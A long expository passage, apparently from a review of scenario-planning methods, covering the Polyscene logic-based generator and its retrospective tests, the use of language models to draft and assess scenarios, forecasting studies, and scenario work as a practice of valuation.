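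The analyst first lists the facts that can change. Six of them here are yes-or-no: whether the oil cartel is coordinated, whether the region is at war, whether an embargo is in force, whether the United States has resupplied Israel, whether those two countries are allies, and whether Israel and Egypt are hostile. The seventh, the United States' capacity to withstand economic harm, can be low, normal or high. In 1972 the cartel is coordinated, the United States and Israel are allies, Israel and Egypt are hostile, and the United States' capacity is normal. There is no war, embargo or resupply.

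The analyst then lists the possible events, with what each requires and what it changes:

| Event | Who acts | Main condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| War breaks out | Nobody in the model | Israel and Egypt are hostile | The region is at war |
| Resupply | United States | The region is at war | Israel has new supplies |
| Embargo | Cartel | The United States has resupplied Israel | An embargo is in force, and US capacity falls one level |
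| Cartel splits | Nobody in the model | The cartel is coordinated | The cartel is divided |
| Growth | United States | The cartel is divided | US capacity rises one level |

The analyst also sets a limit on the number of events, called the budget. With a budget of three, the conditions in the table allow 14 sequences, including one in which nothing happens. Most make poor stories. In one, war breaks out, the cartel splits, the economy grows because of the split, and no one responds to the war.

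Polyscene turns the quality criteria into rules that a computer can check:

| Criterion | Polyscene's rule | In the Shell example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Incompatible facts never hold at the same time | A divided cartel cannot keep an embargo in force |
| Plausibility | Actors serve their own aims, events connect with one another, and nobody acts from a situation the story has already passed through | The cartel must want an embargo, and a war must lead to something |
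| Relevance | Something the organisation cares about ends up different | US capacity rises or falls |
| Challenge | The drivers do not end up as the organisation expects | The story cannot end with a united cartel and a peaceful region |
| Differentiation | Each scenario ends with a different combination of driver states | No two stories share the same ending for the cartel and the war |

The program expresses the first four rules in a logic that refers to time. The rule about the embargo, for example, is

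□(embargo → coordinated)

where □ means "at every step" and the arrow means "only if". Checking only the moment when the cartel imposes the embargo would not be enough, because the cartel could split afterwards. The rule therefore rejects the sequence of war, resupply, embargo and split at its fourth event.

Polyscene gives each actor a score to judge whether an action serves that actor's aims. The United States gets 0, 1 or 2 points for low, normal or high capacity, plus 1 point if it has resupplied Israel. Its score starts at 1, stays there when war breaks out, rises to 2 with the resupply and falls back to 1 with the embargo. The cartel's score rises from 0 to 1 when it imposes the embargo. The resupply and the embargo both pass because each raises the score of the actor that takes it. An action can also pass if it is a response to another actor's move or prepares for a later action that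 meets the test.

Only two of the 14 sequences remain. Ten are excluded because they contain a war or a split that no actor later responds to, and two because they leave US capacity unchanged. In the first remaining sequence, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the second, the cartel splits and the economy grows. A budget of four adds a third outcome, a divided cartel in a region at war. Six sequences lead to this outcome, because the war only has to come before the resupply and the split before the growth. Polyscene returns only one of the six.

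### What the rules exclude

These rules depend on judgements that a reader of the finished scenarios could easily overlook. If the analyst had not written down that the cartel wants an embargo, the plausibility rule would have rejected the embargo story, the scenario that made Shell's exercise famous.

The challenge rule excludes the future that Shell's surprise-free scenario assumed, with a united cartel and a peaceful region. Polyscene lets analysts switch off individual rules, and a team that wanted to keep a surprise-free scenario in its set, as Wack did, would have to switch off this one.

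The relevance rule has a different weakness, which is that it compares only the beginning and end of a story. For example, a factory might run out of parts in March, lose its biggest customer and be fully stocked again by December. If the organisation's only stated concern is its stock of parts, the rule treats this story as irrelevant.

Polyscene also groups stories by their endings and keeps only the first qualifying sequence the solver finds for each ending. The playground crash and the lobbying campaign would count as the same scenario, and the parcel company would see only one of them. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the analyst choose the sequence. A team could also study the alternative routes directly. *The Structure of Scenarios* (Fioretti, 2025) analyses the links between alternatives and their consequences, looking for different alternatives that share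 a consequence and similar ones that lead to different consequences.

### Looking back from 2026

Abdelwahed and colleagues also tried Polyscene on two real subjects, starting from 1 January 2021 and comparing the results with events up to 1 January 2026. The first subject was war among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, each of which can end up at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable outcomes.

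The model had 65 types of action, ranging from public statements to fighting, based on an existing classification of how states deal with each other. It rated relations between each pair of countries on a four-step scale of neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict. A script set the starting levels by combining a week of news events from the GDELT database, which codes news reports automatically, with tables of alliances, borders and sanctions. This produced three hostile pairs (Iran with Israel, Ukraine and the United States) and four tense ones (Russia with Israel, Ukraine and the United States, and China with the United States). The other eight were neutral.

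With a budget of five events, Polyscene returned eight scenarios:

| Pairs at war at the end | Which of these wars happened by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–Ukraine | None |
| Russia–United States | None |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia–Ukraine |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–United States | Iran–United States |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–United States | Both |
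| Iran–United States and Russia–United States | Iran–United States |

Five pairs of countries are at war in the set of scenarios, and three of those pairs did fight: Russia and Ukraine from February 2022, Iran and Israel in 2024 and 2025, and Iran and the United States in June 2025. For each of these three wars, at least one scenario ends with that war and no other. None of the ten pairs that remain at peace throughout the set went to war.

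Much of this apparent success comes from knowing which countries were on bad terms in 2021. All five pairs in the set came from the seven that were already hostile or tense. Picking five of those seven at random would include all three wars 29% of the time, compared with about 2% when picking five from all 15 pairs. A newspaper reader would also have known about these tensions. Iran and the United States had exchanged strikes a year earlier, and Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the Donbas since 2014.

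Comparing whole outcomes gives a weaker result. Each scenario lists the pairs at war and implies that the others are not. The war between Russia and Ukraine continued from February 2022 to the end of the period, so any outcome without it matches no later date in the period. Only the scenario with that war alone ever matches the full list of wars. In June 2025 all three wars were under way at once, and no scenario in the set has that combination. Abdelwahed and colleagues report that a budget of seven events yields 11 outcomes, one of which combines the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–United States wars.

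The scenarios often got the sequence of events wrong even when they got the outcome right. In the scenario for Ukraine, Russia makes demands, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, Ukraine threatens Russia, and Russia then masses its forces and attacks. The demands and the build-up resemble what happened, but Iran went on to supply Russia with drones. In the scenario with only an Iran–United States war, Iran strikes first, but in reality the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and Iran then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. A company using these scenarios to look for early warnings would have watched for some of the wrong signs.

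### Shipping routes

The second subject was disruption to shipping at the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and Baltimore's port. The Suez model concerned a European manufacturer that receives parts from Asia. Its three drivers were whether the canal is closed, whether container lines have diverted their ships, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line.

Polyscene returned three Suez scenarios, and the outcomes of two match real events. One ends with the canal closed and ships diverted, as happened when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal from 23 to 29 March 2021 and some ships went round Africa. Abdelwahed and colleagues do not count this match as a success because they had used the same incident to decide how far traffic must fall before the script treats a route as closed. Another ends with ships diverted and the canal open, as happened from mid-December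 2023, when attacks in the Red Sea led container lines to avoid the canal. The third ends with the canal closed and no ships diverted, which did not happen.

These matches are weak evidence because the set was almost certain to contain them. A route can be closed or not, and traffic can be diverted or not, which gives four combinations. Polyscene returned all but the one in which nothing changed, so any closure or diversion had to match one of its three scenarios. The sets for the other routes also covered closure, diversion and both. They included the closure of Baltimore's port after a ship hit the Key Bridge in March 2024, when container lines used other ports, and a partial diversion from the Panama Canal during a drought. None of the three outcomes for the Strait of Hormuz occurred in the period.

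The Suez set failed on the third driver, which was a harder test. None of its scenarios included a stoppage, but in January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants because the Red Sea diversions had delayed parts and materials. In the model, the manufacturer starts with two units of stock, so the line can stop only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. That sequence exceeds the limit of five events, and even raising the limit to seven added no new outcome to the Suez set.

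Polyscene's budget favors futures that are only a few events from the present, although Abdelwahed and colleagues say that Polyscene gives familiar futures no advantage because it does not rank scenarios by likelihood. The analyst decides what counts as an event. A late delivery is one event whether it is a day or a month late. If the analyst had made "parts arrive too late to keep the line running" a single event, the stoppages would probably have appeared. Similarly, a war between two hostile countries takes two events, massing forces and striking, while a war between two countries with tense relations also requires a threat.

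The Red Sea scenario also gives the wrong reason for the diversion. In Polyscene's version, demand for parts surges, something blocks the canal, ships go round Africa, the manufacturer inflates its order, and the authorities clear the canal. The real diversions followed attacks on ships and were still happening two years later. The model included attacks on ships, but the solver first found a sequence with a blockage. A manufacturer that prepared for the blockage might have stocked enough parts for a few weeks, which would have been little help against a diversion lasting years.

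### Rules written after the events

Abdelwahed and colleagues took some precautions against hindsight. The script read only data from before the starting date, they used news from 2020 to set the thresholds for classifying countries, and the actions in the shipping model came from literature published before 2021. The choice of a five-event budget matters less than it might seem, since a budget of four gives the same five single-war outcomes.

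But they designed the models in 2026, when they knew what had happened. They chose six countries that included both sides of all three wars, and four shipping routes, three of which had suffered well-known disruptions. They also decided what each action requires, which motives to include and how much weight to give them. Knowing the outcome can influence a rule even if nobody adjusts it deliberately. For example, a careful researcher who had watched Russia mass troops on Ukraine's border would find it natural to write a rule that wars begin with massed forces.

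Abdelwahed and colleagues present the comparison with later events as an illustration, not a standalone test. They could test the model more rigorously by running it on dozens of other dates and groups of countries, with the 65 actions and all the thresholds fixed. They would also need to compare its results with those of a simple rule, such as choosing the pairs of countries with the worst relations. Better still, they could publish scenarios for 2027 to 2031 now, before anyone knows which wars to include.

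### Events nobody modelled

Polyscene can't produce an event that the analyst left out of the model, whatever the budget. During the drought in Panama, the shipping company Maersk moved one service's cargo across the country by rail. The model had no railway, so Polyscene routed the ships through the Strait of Magellan. It also gave a blockage as the cause of the diversion, although the model included low water as an event.

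A person writing a scenario by hand can add the railway halfway through. With Polyscene, someone has to define the new action, its conditions and its effects, then run the program again. Building the model takes much longer than rerunning it, which takes seconds. The conflict model could follow an established classification of what states do to each other. For shipping, Abdelwahed and colleagues found no such classification, so they assembled 17 actions from five sources and worked out the conditions and effects themselves.

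Scenarios about new technologies are probably even harder, because much of the uncertainty is about what people will do with the technology. If the parcel company listed crashes, new rules and price cuts, Polyscene would find combinations that the company's planners had missed. But its scenarios would not include residents shooting at the drones, or smugglers being the first to use them profitably, unless someone had already put those events in the model.

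## Drafting scenarios with language models

A language model can write smugglers into a story about delivery drones without anyone first defining smuggling as an event. Polyscene can't do this, and BERT, the older model behind SAAM, could only pick out words that somebody had already written. However, a team that uses a language model loses any guarantee that each event fits with the ones before it.

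UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes a mid-2025 World Economic Forum and OECD survey of 167 foresight experts from 55 countries. In the survey, AI use was 69% for analysing or clustering trends, 63% for developing scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change.

### From research assistant to whole panel

In the lightest use of language models, people still decide what the scenarios contain. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, made a set of scenarios in early 2025. Its strategy team first wrote down the "ghost scenario", the future that its executives already took for granted, and grouped the assumptions into 15 topics. Language models found sources on each topic, which the staff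 read themselves. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI will create skilled jobs or that it will widely displace workers, and mapped events that could lead to different outcomes by 2040. The team merged the overlapping maps and kept three alternatives to the ghost scenario. A language model then turned all four scenarios into narratives about life in Britain in 2040.

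Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to produce the narratives and accompanying videos by 40% at Unum and by 50% at Fazer, a Finnish food company. Two of the four authors work for these companies, and the estimate excludes the interviews and workshops. QUT's *Outsmarting uncertainty* reports that a pilot saved about 60% of the cost of delivering scenarios, and counts producing eight scenarios instead of the usual four as a further gain. The extra four help only if they differ from the rest and somebody has time to use them.

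Ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, left more of the writing to the model. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues gave them a table of seven themes in recycling and asked two groups to pick one direction for each theme. The managers attended a presentation while a facilitator typed their choices into ChatGPT, which drafted the scenarios. They therefore saw no more of the writing than participants in conventional exercises, which the researchers had criticised because participants supply ideas and later receive finished stories from a "black box".

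Models can also take the participants' place. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses generated text instead of experts' comments in a Delphi study, which normally polls experts over several rounds. Ross and Ross's simulated German energy panel replaces participants most fully, because one model proposes the drivers, scores their interactions, plays the stakeholders and chooses the numbers.

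### What people and the model decided

The scoring of that panel's cross-impact matrix is only the first of four stages. Ross and Ross ran all four without intervening, but they had already made many of the decisions when they wrote the instructions:

| Stage | What people fixed | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | The question, the period from 2025 to 2050, a common briefing and the fields of five experts | 15 drivers, their states and starting points, the influence scores and forbidden combinations |
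| Pathways | The method of calculation | The size of the random shocks and how fast uncertainty grows |
| Selection | Ten stakeholder roles and a preference for net-zero emissions by 2050 | Four finalists, the criteria, weights and scores, and the winner |
| Numbers | The fields of three modelling experts | The variables, such as the carbon price, and their values and ranges |

For each item, the prompt required every simulated expert to state a position with reasons, then argue, and finally agree with the others on a single answer. The model worked in batches to keep the discussion within the amount of text it can process at once. Ordinary software then generated 10,000 pathways from the agreed scores.

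To choose among the finalists, each stakeholder role gave weights to criteria such as feasibility and equity. The value of pathway p is the average of the roles' weighted scores:

V(p) = (1/R) × Σᵣ Σ_c w(r, c) × s(p, c)

Here R is the number of roles, w(r, c) is the weight that role r gives to criterion c, and s(p, c) is the pathway's score on that criterion. Suppose industry gives speed a weight of 0.8 and public acceptance 0.2, while a civil-society group gives them 0.3 and 0.7. A fast pathway scores 5 for speed and 2 for acceptance, and a popular one scores 3 and 4. The fast pathway wins 3.65 to 3.45. If a second civil-society group with the same weights joins the panel, the popular one wins 3.53 to 3.40. Whoever picks the roles can therefore change the result without changing the scores.

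The finished package contained one full pathway, a few alternatives and some extreme cases for 2050. In the chosen pathway, Germany approaches net zero with little hydrogen, and climate policy tightens only in 2045. The model generated this pathway, but Ross and Ross strongly influenced the outcome, because their instructions allowed a high-emissions pathway to win only if the panel justified an exception. They say the process takes days instead of months. They did not give the same task to a human panel, so nobody knows whether people would have produced a better package.

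### Comparisons with people

Research on ChatGPT's scenarios began soon after its release. Spaniol and Rowland (2023), in *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, discussed whether the field should adopt such tools. Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, asked 42 experts to label short samples as human or machine-made. On average, human samples received 11 votes for "human" and 21 for "machine", while GPT-4's received 19 for "human". But each "scenario" was a single sentence, too short to contain a storyline. The models also gave nearly the same answer for different dates. Asked about European ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-4 predicted each time that renewable hydrogen would have become an important energy carrier.

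Few studies have yet directly compared whole scenarios from people with those from current models. The most informative recent experiment compares components of scenarios. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used a Futures Wheel, an exercise that starts with one development and repeatedly asks what would happen next. They applied it to a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers.

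Fröhling and colleagues had six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each given a different attitude to AI, work through three rounds of consequences, and repeated this 30 times for each subject. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise individually, some of whom could use AI to help. Then 170 specialists rated 103 of the models' risks, and another 120 specialists rated 89 from the human exercise, on scales from 1 to 5. The raters did not know who or what had produced the risks.

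| Measure | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unique risks per subject | 27 to 47 in an average run | 7 to 20 without AI, 13 to 32 with it |
| Novelty | 2.64 to 2.99 | Mostly between 1 and 2.3 |
| Likelihood | 3.57 to 3.84 | Higher than the model's |
| Share judged systemic | 93% | 12% to 43% without AI, except for one group at 100% |

"Systemic" here means that the harm could spread widely through society. The models' instructions defined a systemic consequence, so the 93% partly shows that the models followed instructions. The novelty scores are more interesting, although even the model's best average was just below the middle of the scale. Each specialist rated risks from only one source, so the two panels may have used the scale differently.

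Seven specialists with more experience in the subjects judged about 75% of the model's risks to be systemic. They found the lists broad, and one mentioned risks they had "never thought about in this way". They rejected some risks as too vague or as applying to any AI product. They also added 19 risks, including a child who tells the toy about abuse that no adult ever hears of, and an unregulated market in drugs for assisted death. A scenario writer could build a scene around the abused child much more easily than around entries in the model's list for the toy such as "erosion of democratic discourse".

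These results favour using a model to lengthen a list and people to choose items from it and make them concrete. They don't show whether people or models write better scenarios, because a list of risks doesn't need a plot or items that fit together. GPT-4.1 mini was also a weak representative of the technology. In a trial, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini, but the team chose the smaller model because it was about four times faster and 75 times cheaper.

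Some teams also have models do the grading, which is a poor substitute for human raters. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers and a language model both rated model-written scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. The workers gave them 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.70 for usefulness, and the model gave them 4.81 and 3.38. Their ratings differed most on novelty. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 assess scenarios written with qwen-3.5-max. Claude also proposed the seven criteria, and it rated the quality of the domain analysis "strong" without mentioning a limitation. Such an assessment may catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that a planner would find the scenarios useful.

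Human ratings depend on who the raters think wrote the text. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes research in which readers gave AI-written short stories higher average scores than human-written ones, but preferred stories they thought a person had written. Scenarios may therefore get lower ratings if raters are told that ChatGPT wrote them.

### Fluent text that contradicts itself

Abdelwahed and colleagues object that model-written narratives read smoothly but are often inconsistent. The best evidence for this comes from storytelling rather than scenario work. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports an experiment in which Ilinykh and colleagues compared stories that people and five language models wrote about the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored highest for coherence, and a longer prompt that made the models attend to every image did not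 close the gap. A description of images is easier to check than a description of 2036, so inconsistencies in a scenario could grow larger before anybody noticed.

Ross and Ross tried a different remedy, calculating a consistent combination of drivers before writing the story. This rules out some contradictions, but others remain in their published results. In the summary of the chosen pathway, a "decisive shift" comes in 2035, but in the account of the numbers, emissions stay flat through 2040 and fall after policy tightens in 2045. A modeller would need to know which account is right. The simulated panel reviewed the storylines for tensions, but Ross and Ross did not measure how many it caught or missed.

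### Sets that vary little

Teams that ask similar models for four futures may all receive much the same four. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) raised this worry more generally after finding that different models' metaphors for time fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. People also often compare time to a river, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replies that similarity means little without a baseline, and that the earlier work had not measured how similar people's answers would be.

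D K and Hatzel (2026) provide such a baseline for fiction in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* They used human judges and three automatic methods to compare stories by ten models with stories people had posted on a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. It made little difference to tell the models what to avoid or to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

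The finding applies only partly to scenarios, because the human stories came from many separate authors, while a company's scenarios usually come from one team that has spent weeks in the same meetings. In Borås, the two groups of managers chose the same direction on four of the seven themes, including more reuse and more complex materials, before ChatGPT wrote anything. Unum's team agreed on contrasting storylines before asking a model to write them up, which should keep the model from merging them. Ramirez and colleagues did not test this by comparing Unum's scenarios with a set that a model had planned from the start.

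### Assumptions about which futures are normal

A model trained on existing text is likely to repeat the futures that people already write about. When Fröhling and colleagues ran a pilot without assigning attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks. They then gave each of the six copies of the model one attitude (alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic). In the main runs, risks made up about 37% of the consequences for the toy and 53% for the griefbot.

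This is one of the few remedies that anybody has measured, and it changed the tone considerably. But three of the six attitudes are gloomy and three are not, so the team largely chose the balance of tone itself. The attitudes did much less to widen the range of subjects. The risks from separate runs fell into political, economic, social and other categories in almost the same proportions. All three models the team tried produced almost no environmental effects, although both specialists who reviewed the toy pointed to the electronic waste that its widespread use could create. The human participants also left gaps, naming no political or economic risks.

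Instructions can add assumptions of their own. In the German study, before the simulated stakeholders saw any pathways, a screening step removed those with setbacks after progress, late rushes or large jumps that lacked a credible explanation. Such rules make a set tidier, but a planner preparing for a sudden reversal might want to see the rejected pathways. The OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI) advises users to check generated scenarios for prejudice, correct each response before sending the next prompt, and disclose where they used AI. This is sensible advice, but users who share the model's assumptions may not notice anything to correct.

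### Invented facts

A scenario should describe the present accurately, even though it invents the future. If a model generates the false claim that the regulator already lets one operator at the parcel company supervise twenty drones, the error will affect every story that starts from it. Readers may also find this error harder to spot than a strange event in 2035, because it looks like background.

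*AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) tried retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents along with the question. Two of the authors judged that 30 of 34 generated scenarios (88%) clearly depicted the impacts specified in the prompts. A climate expert and two small language models then scored these 30 on several criteria, including faithfulness to the documents. Faithfulness measures whether the text is grounded in its sources, not whether the sources are correct or up to date. The 88% doesn't measure accuracy either, because a scenario can clearly depict the requested drought and still get past rainfall figures wrong.

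Unum's staff went back to the original documents, and Fazer asked outside experts to review its scenarios and the data behind them. Ramirez and colleagues do not report how many errors these checks found. The transcripts of the German panel show why the model chose a figure, but an auditor would still have to look up whether it is right.

### Forecasting is a different skill

A model that writes dull or inconsistent scenarios could still be a good forecaster. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) distinguishes estimating a likely outcome from exploring several possible outcomes and discussing which would be desirable. Estimates are much easier to test, because researchers can eventually compare them with what happened.

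Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested the foresight of language models on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons), which produced a complete ranking. 346 managers made the same kind of comparison from the same information, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects under supervision and without technology.

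Csaszar and colleagues then compared the rankings with the money raised, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. Neither pooled forecasts nor combinations of people and models beat it. A company would have had to pick Gemini before seeing the results, but the choice of model mattered less because several were well ahead of every human.

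This is strong evidence of skill at forecasting fundraising, and newer models have appeared since. It doesn't show whether the same models write good scenarios. The tournament supplied the projects, the question and the measure of success, whereas a scenario writer has to work out what could happen and which uncertainties matter. A forecaster also does well by favouring the more likely outcome. If *Grounded*, the parcel company's future with strict flight rules and excellent batteries, has a 10% chance, a good forecaster will bet against it. The company may still need that scenario, because it could lose its investment in the depots if *Grounded* happens.

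Forecasting skill could still help by estimating how likely each corner of the grid is, which the two-axis method leaves out. A model could estimate the chances of loose flight rules and of better batteries, and the company could use these estimates to weigh the three large depots against the cautious lease. However, the Kickstarter projects had already launched and were seeking funding, while the depots depend on rules and batteries in 2036. The company would have to wait ten years to learn whether a model is reliable that far ahead. Meanwhile, it could test the model on nearer questions, such as whether the regulator will relax the pilot requirement next year.

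## How scenario work assigns value to futures

A good forecast could give the parcel company the probability of *Grounded*, but it would not settle whether *Grounded* is a bad future. The title suggests failure because the company's drones can't make deliveries. Residents under the flight path might call the same events *Quiet nights*, and a hospital that receives blood samples by air might call them *Clear skies*.

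In *Scenario development as valuation*, Metz and Hartley (2020) argue that making scenarios is a practice of valuation. *Valuation Studies and the Critique of Valuation* (Doganova, Giraudeau and colleagues, 2014) defines valuation as any social practice in which people establish, assess, negotiate or contest the value of something. Auctions, restaurant guides and exam marks all fit this definition. On this view, a team that sets out only to describe possible futures also ranks them, because it decides which ones deserve a decision maker's attention and presents some as better than others.

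### Four mechanisms

Metz and Hartley name four mechanisms: commensuration, categorization, narrative and performativity. The parcel company's exercise contains all of them.

Commensuration means putting unlike things on a common scale. Wages come in money per hour, noise in decibels and flight rules in pages of regulation. To rank them, the team had to ask how much each one mattered to the depots, which turned a resident's lost sleep into a risk to a building project. Suppose the team scored its five uncertain drivers from 1 to 5, and a residents' association then scored them by how much they mattered to the neighbourhood:

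| Driver | Company | Residents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight rules | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Battery performance | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Tolerance of noise | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Couriers' wages | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Volume of online shopping | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

If all five factors are equally uncertain, the company's scores make flight rules and batteries the two axes. Using the averages instead makes the axes flight rules and noise, which changes all four scenarios. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two groups answered different questions.

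People treat things differently depending on how they categorize them. The team classed the van drivers' retirements as predetermined, so no story examines them. A trade union might have classed them as uncertain, because better pay or part-time work could persuade some drivers to stay. Similarly, a team that thinks of drones as aircraft will worry about crashes and pilots, while a team that thinks of them as flying cameras will worry about what they record over people's gardens.

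Narrative gives events a beginning, a main character and an ending. If *Grounded* opens with the regulator tightening the rules, the regulator looks like an obstacle, but the same rules look like a sensible response if the story opens a year earlier with a drone falling on a playground.

A scenario's title can influence how readers value a future, even when its writers try to stay neutral. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes NanoFutures, an Arizona State University project whose researchers wrote short "scenes" about future nanotechnology products. They left out the social consequences so that readers could raise their own concerns. One scene, titled "Barless Prison", describes a drug that is injected into prisoners and activated by a radio signal if they cross a boundary. The title draws attention to the missing bars and away from the injection.

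Performativity means that describing a future changes what people do, and so changes the future. If the parcel company publishes *Open sky*, landlords may reinforce their roofs for landing pads, which makes *Open sky* more likely. Publishing a scenario can also make it less likely. A published story about a crash on a playground may lead the regulator to ban flights over schools, which prevents the crash.

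*A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) applies this idea to energy scenarios. It draws on the sociologist Jens Beckert, who regards economic forecasts and projections of new technology as "fictional expectations". They add assumptions to known facts to make a convincing story. According to Beckert, their function is to coordinate economic activity, not to predict the future. For example, if a grid operator, a turbine maker and a bank all plan from the same scenario for offshore wind, each has some reason to expect the others to be ready.

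Some teams want their scenarios to be performative, meaning that they influence what happens. In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright discuss the Mont Fleur scenarios, which a mixed group of South Africans wrote before the end of white rule. In one of them, "Icarus", the new government's spending spree causes balance-of-payments problems and a falling currency. The organisers distributed 20,000 copies of the full report, ran more than 100 workshops and arranged televised debates, hoping that people who had read about such a future would avoid it.

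Performativity is probably the hardest of the four mechanisms to demonstrate. A bank that finances a wind farm may have acted on a scenario, or it may have responded to the same falling prices that the scenario's writers saw. The same doubt applies to possible recent cases such as AI 2027, a widely read 2025 scenario about superhuman AI. Performativity also makes scenarios harder to check against events, because a warning that people heeded looks afterwards like a future the writers got wrong.

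### From the sources to the title

The mechanisms enter the exercise at different stages, and some do so long before anyone writes a story:

| Stage | Example from the drone exercise | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | The team asks how parcels might travel, not what the sky over the city is for | Categorization |
| Choosing sources | Trade websites count as evidence and neighbourhood forums as gossip | Categorization |
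| Ranking drivers | Lost sleep and battery life both get a score for their effect on the depots | Commensuration |
| Defining projections | "Strict" covers both a total ban and a rule of one pilot per aircraft | Categorization |
| Choosing combinations | A single consistency score decides which futures get a story | Commensuration |
| Writing | The main character is an investor, a courier or a child on a playground | Narrative |
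| Naming | *Grounded* or *Quiet nights* | Narrative |
| Circulating | Investors and the regulator read the stories and act on them | Performativity |

The early stages limit the later ones. If the mined sources leave out residents and noise never becomes a driver, choosing a title carefully at the end will not add noise to the scenario.

### The elevator company

Metz and Hartley tried out their argument in a consulting project for an international elevator and escalator company. They altered three parts of the usual method: the scanning for material, the interim work on the scenarios, and the development of the scenarios themselves. They drew on research about valuation for these changes, especially research about the role of narratives.

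Each stage of scenario work might affect which futures an elevator company values. Scanning the news for skyscrapers would suggest a future of ever taller buildings, and would probably miss tenants who can't leave home when an old elevator breaks down. In the interim work, a team might file those tenants under "maintenance costs", which treats them as an expense, or under "ageing population", which treats them as customers. The main character in the final stories could be a developer choosing a supplier or someone on the tenth floor waiting for a repair.

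Metz and Hartley report a modest result. They conclude that conscious attention to the practice "can drive subtle shifts in practice", and that seeing scenario work as valuation encourages reflexivity. Reflexive practitioners examine how their own assumptions, methods and interests shape the scenarios, including what they gain or lose in the process.

The evidence for even this modest result is thin. It comes from a single project in which Metz and Hartley changed the method themselves and then described what the changes did. Nobody knows what scenarios the company would have received from the usual method, or whether other consultants would have noticed the same shifts. A shift in how consultants work may also make no difference to what the client decides. Metz and Hartley present the project as an illustration of their ideas, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed test, but it doesn't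 show whether reflexivity improves scenarios.

### Who decides what is plausible

The NanoFutures team had to decide which imaginary products were plausible enough to show to the public. It wrote ten descriptions, drawing on scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, and asked scientists and engineers at the university to look for technical flaws. Selin explains that people tend to dismiss future uses of nanotechnology as "impossible", which prevents discussion.

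Few scientists wanted to take part, even after the team sent a mass mailing and delivered the scenes by hand. Most of those who came already knew the centre that ran the project or had worked on science policy. The people who decided what was plausible were therefore more sympathetic to the exercise than their colleagues, though not necessarily worse judges of the engineering.

The scientists also supplied search terms, which researchers at Georgia Tech used to search 4,700 publications. The team treated existing research as a further sign that a scene was plausible. Using text mining this way makes a technology with many papers seem more plausible, and the number of papers depends partly on what funders have already chosen to pay for.

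Selin acknowledges these weaknesses. She describes the procedure as triangulation, meaning a comparison of several imperfect checks, and does not claim that it validated the scenes. She argues that it is sounder than the usual alternative, in which scientists predict what more money for their own field will do for society. She also concedes that describing the future as a series of products imposes "a framework of capitalism and market forces". The scene about bionic eyes, which can magnify and see in the dark, reads like a sales brochure. It leads readers to wonder who would buy the eyes, but does not raise the issue of whether employers should be allowed to require them.

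In an earlier article, *Trust and the illusive force of scenarios* (2006), Selin argued that scenarios have "value inscriptions" that depend on how the scenarios are produced. Nobody can check whether a scenario is true when it is published, so readers have to decide whether to trust it. Shell's scenarios about oil, for example, are persuasive partly because they come from Shell.

### Choices in a Scottish workshop

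The most detailed account of such choices is *Scenario planning as communicative action* (2017), in which Duckett, McKee and colleagues re-examined workshops they had run for a research programme funded by the Scottish Government. Participants considered what Scotland's cattle and sheep industries would look like in 2040 and how well they would withstand disease.

Duckett and colleagues compared each step of their exercise with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's "ideal speech situation", a discussion in which everyone affected can take part, all have the same chance to speak, nobody deceives anyone, and only the better argument prevails. Habermas accepted that no real discussion meets these conditions. Duckett and colleagues used them as a standard to find where their exercise fell short.

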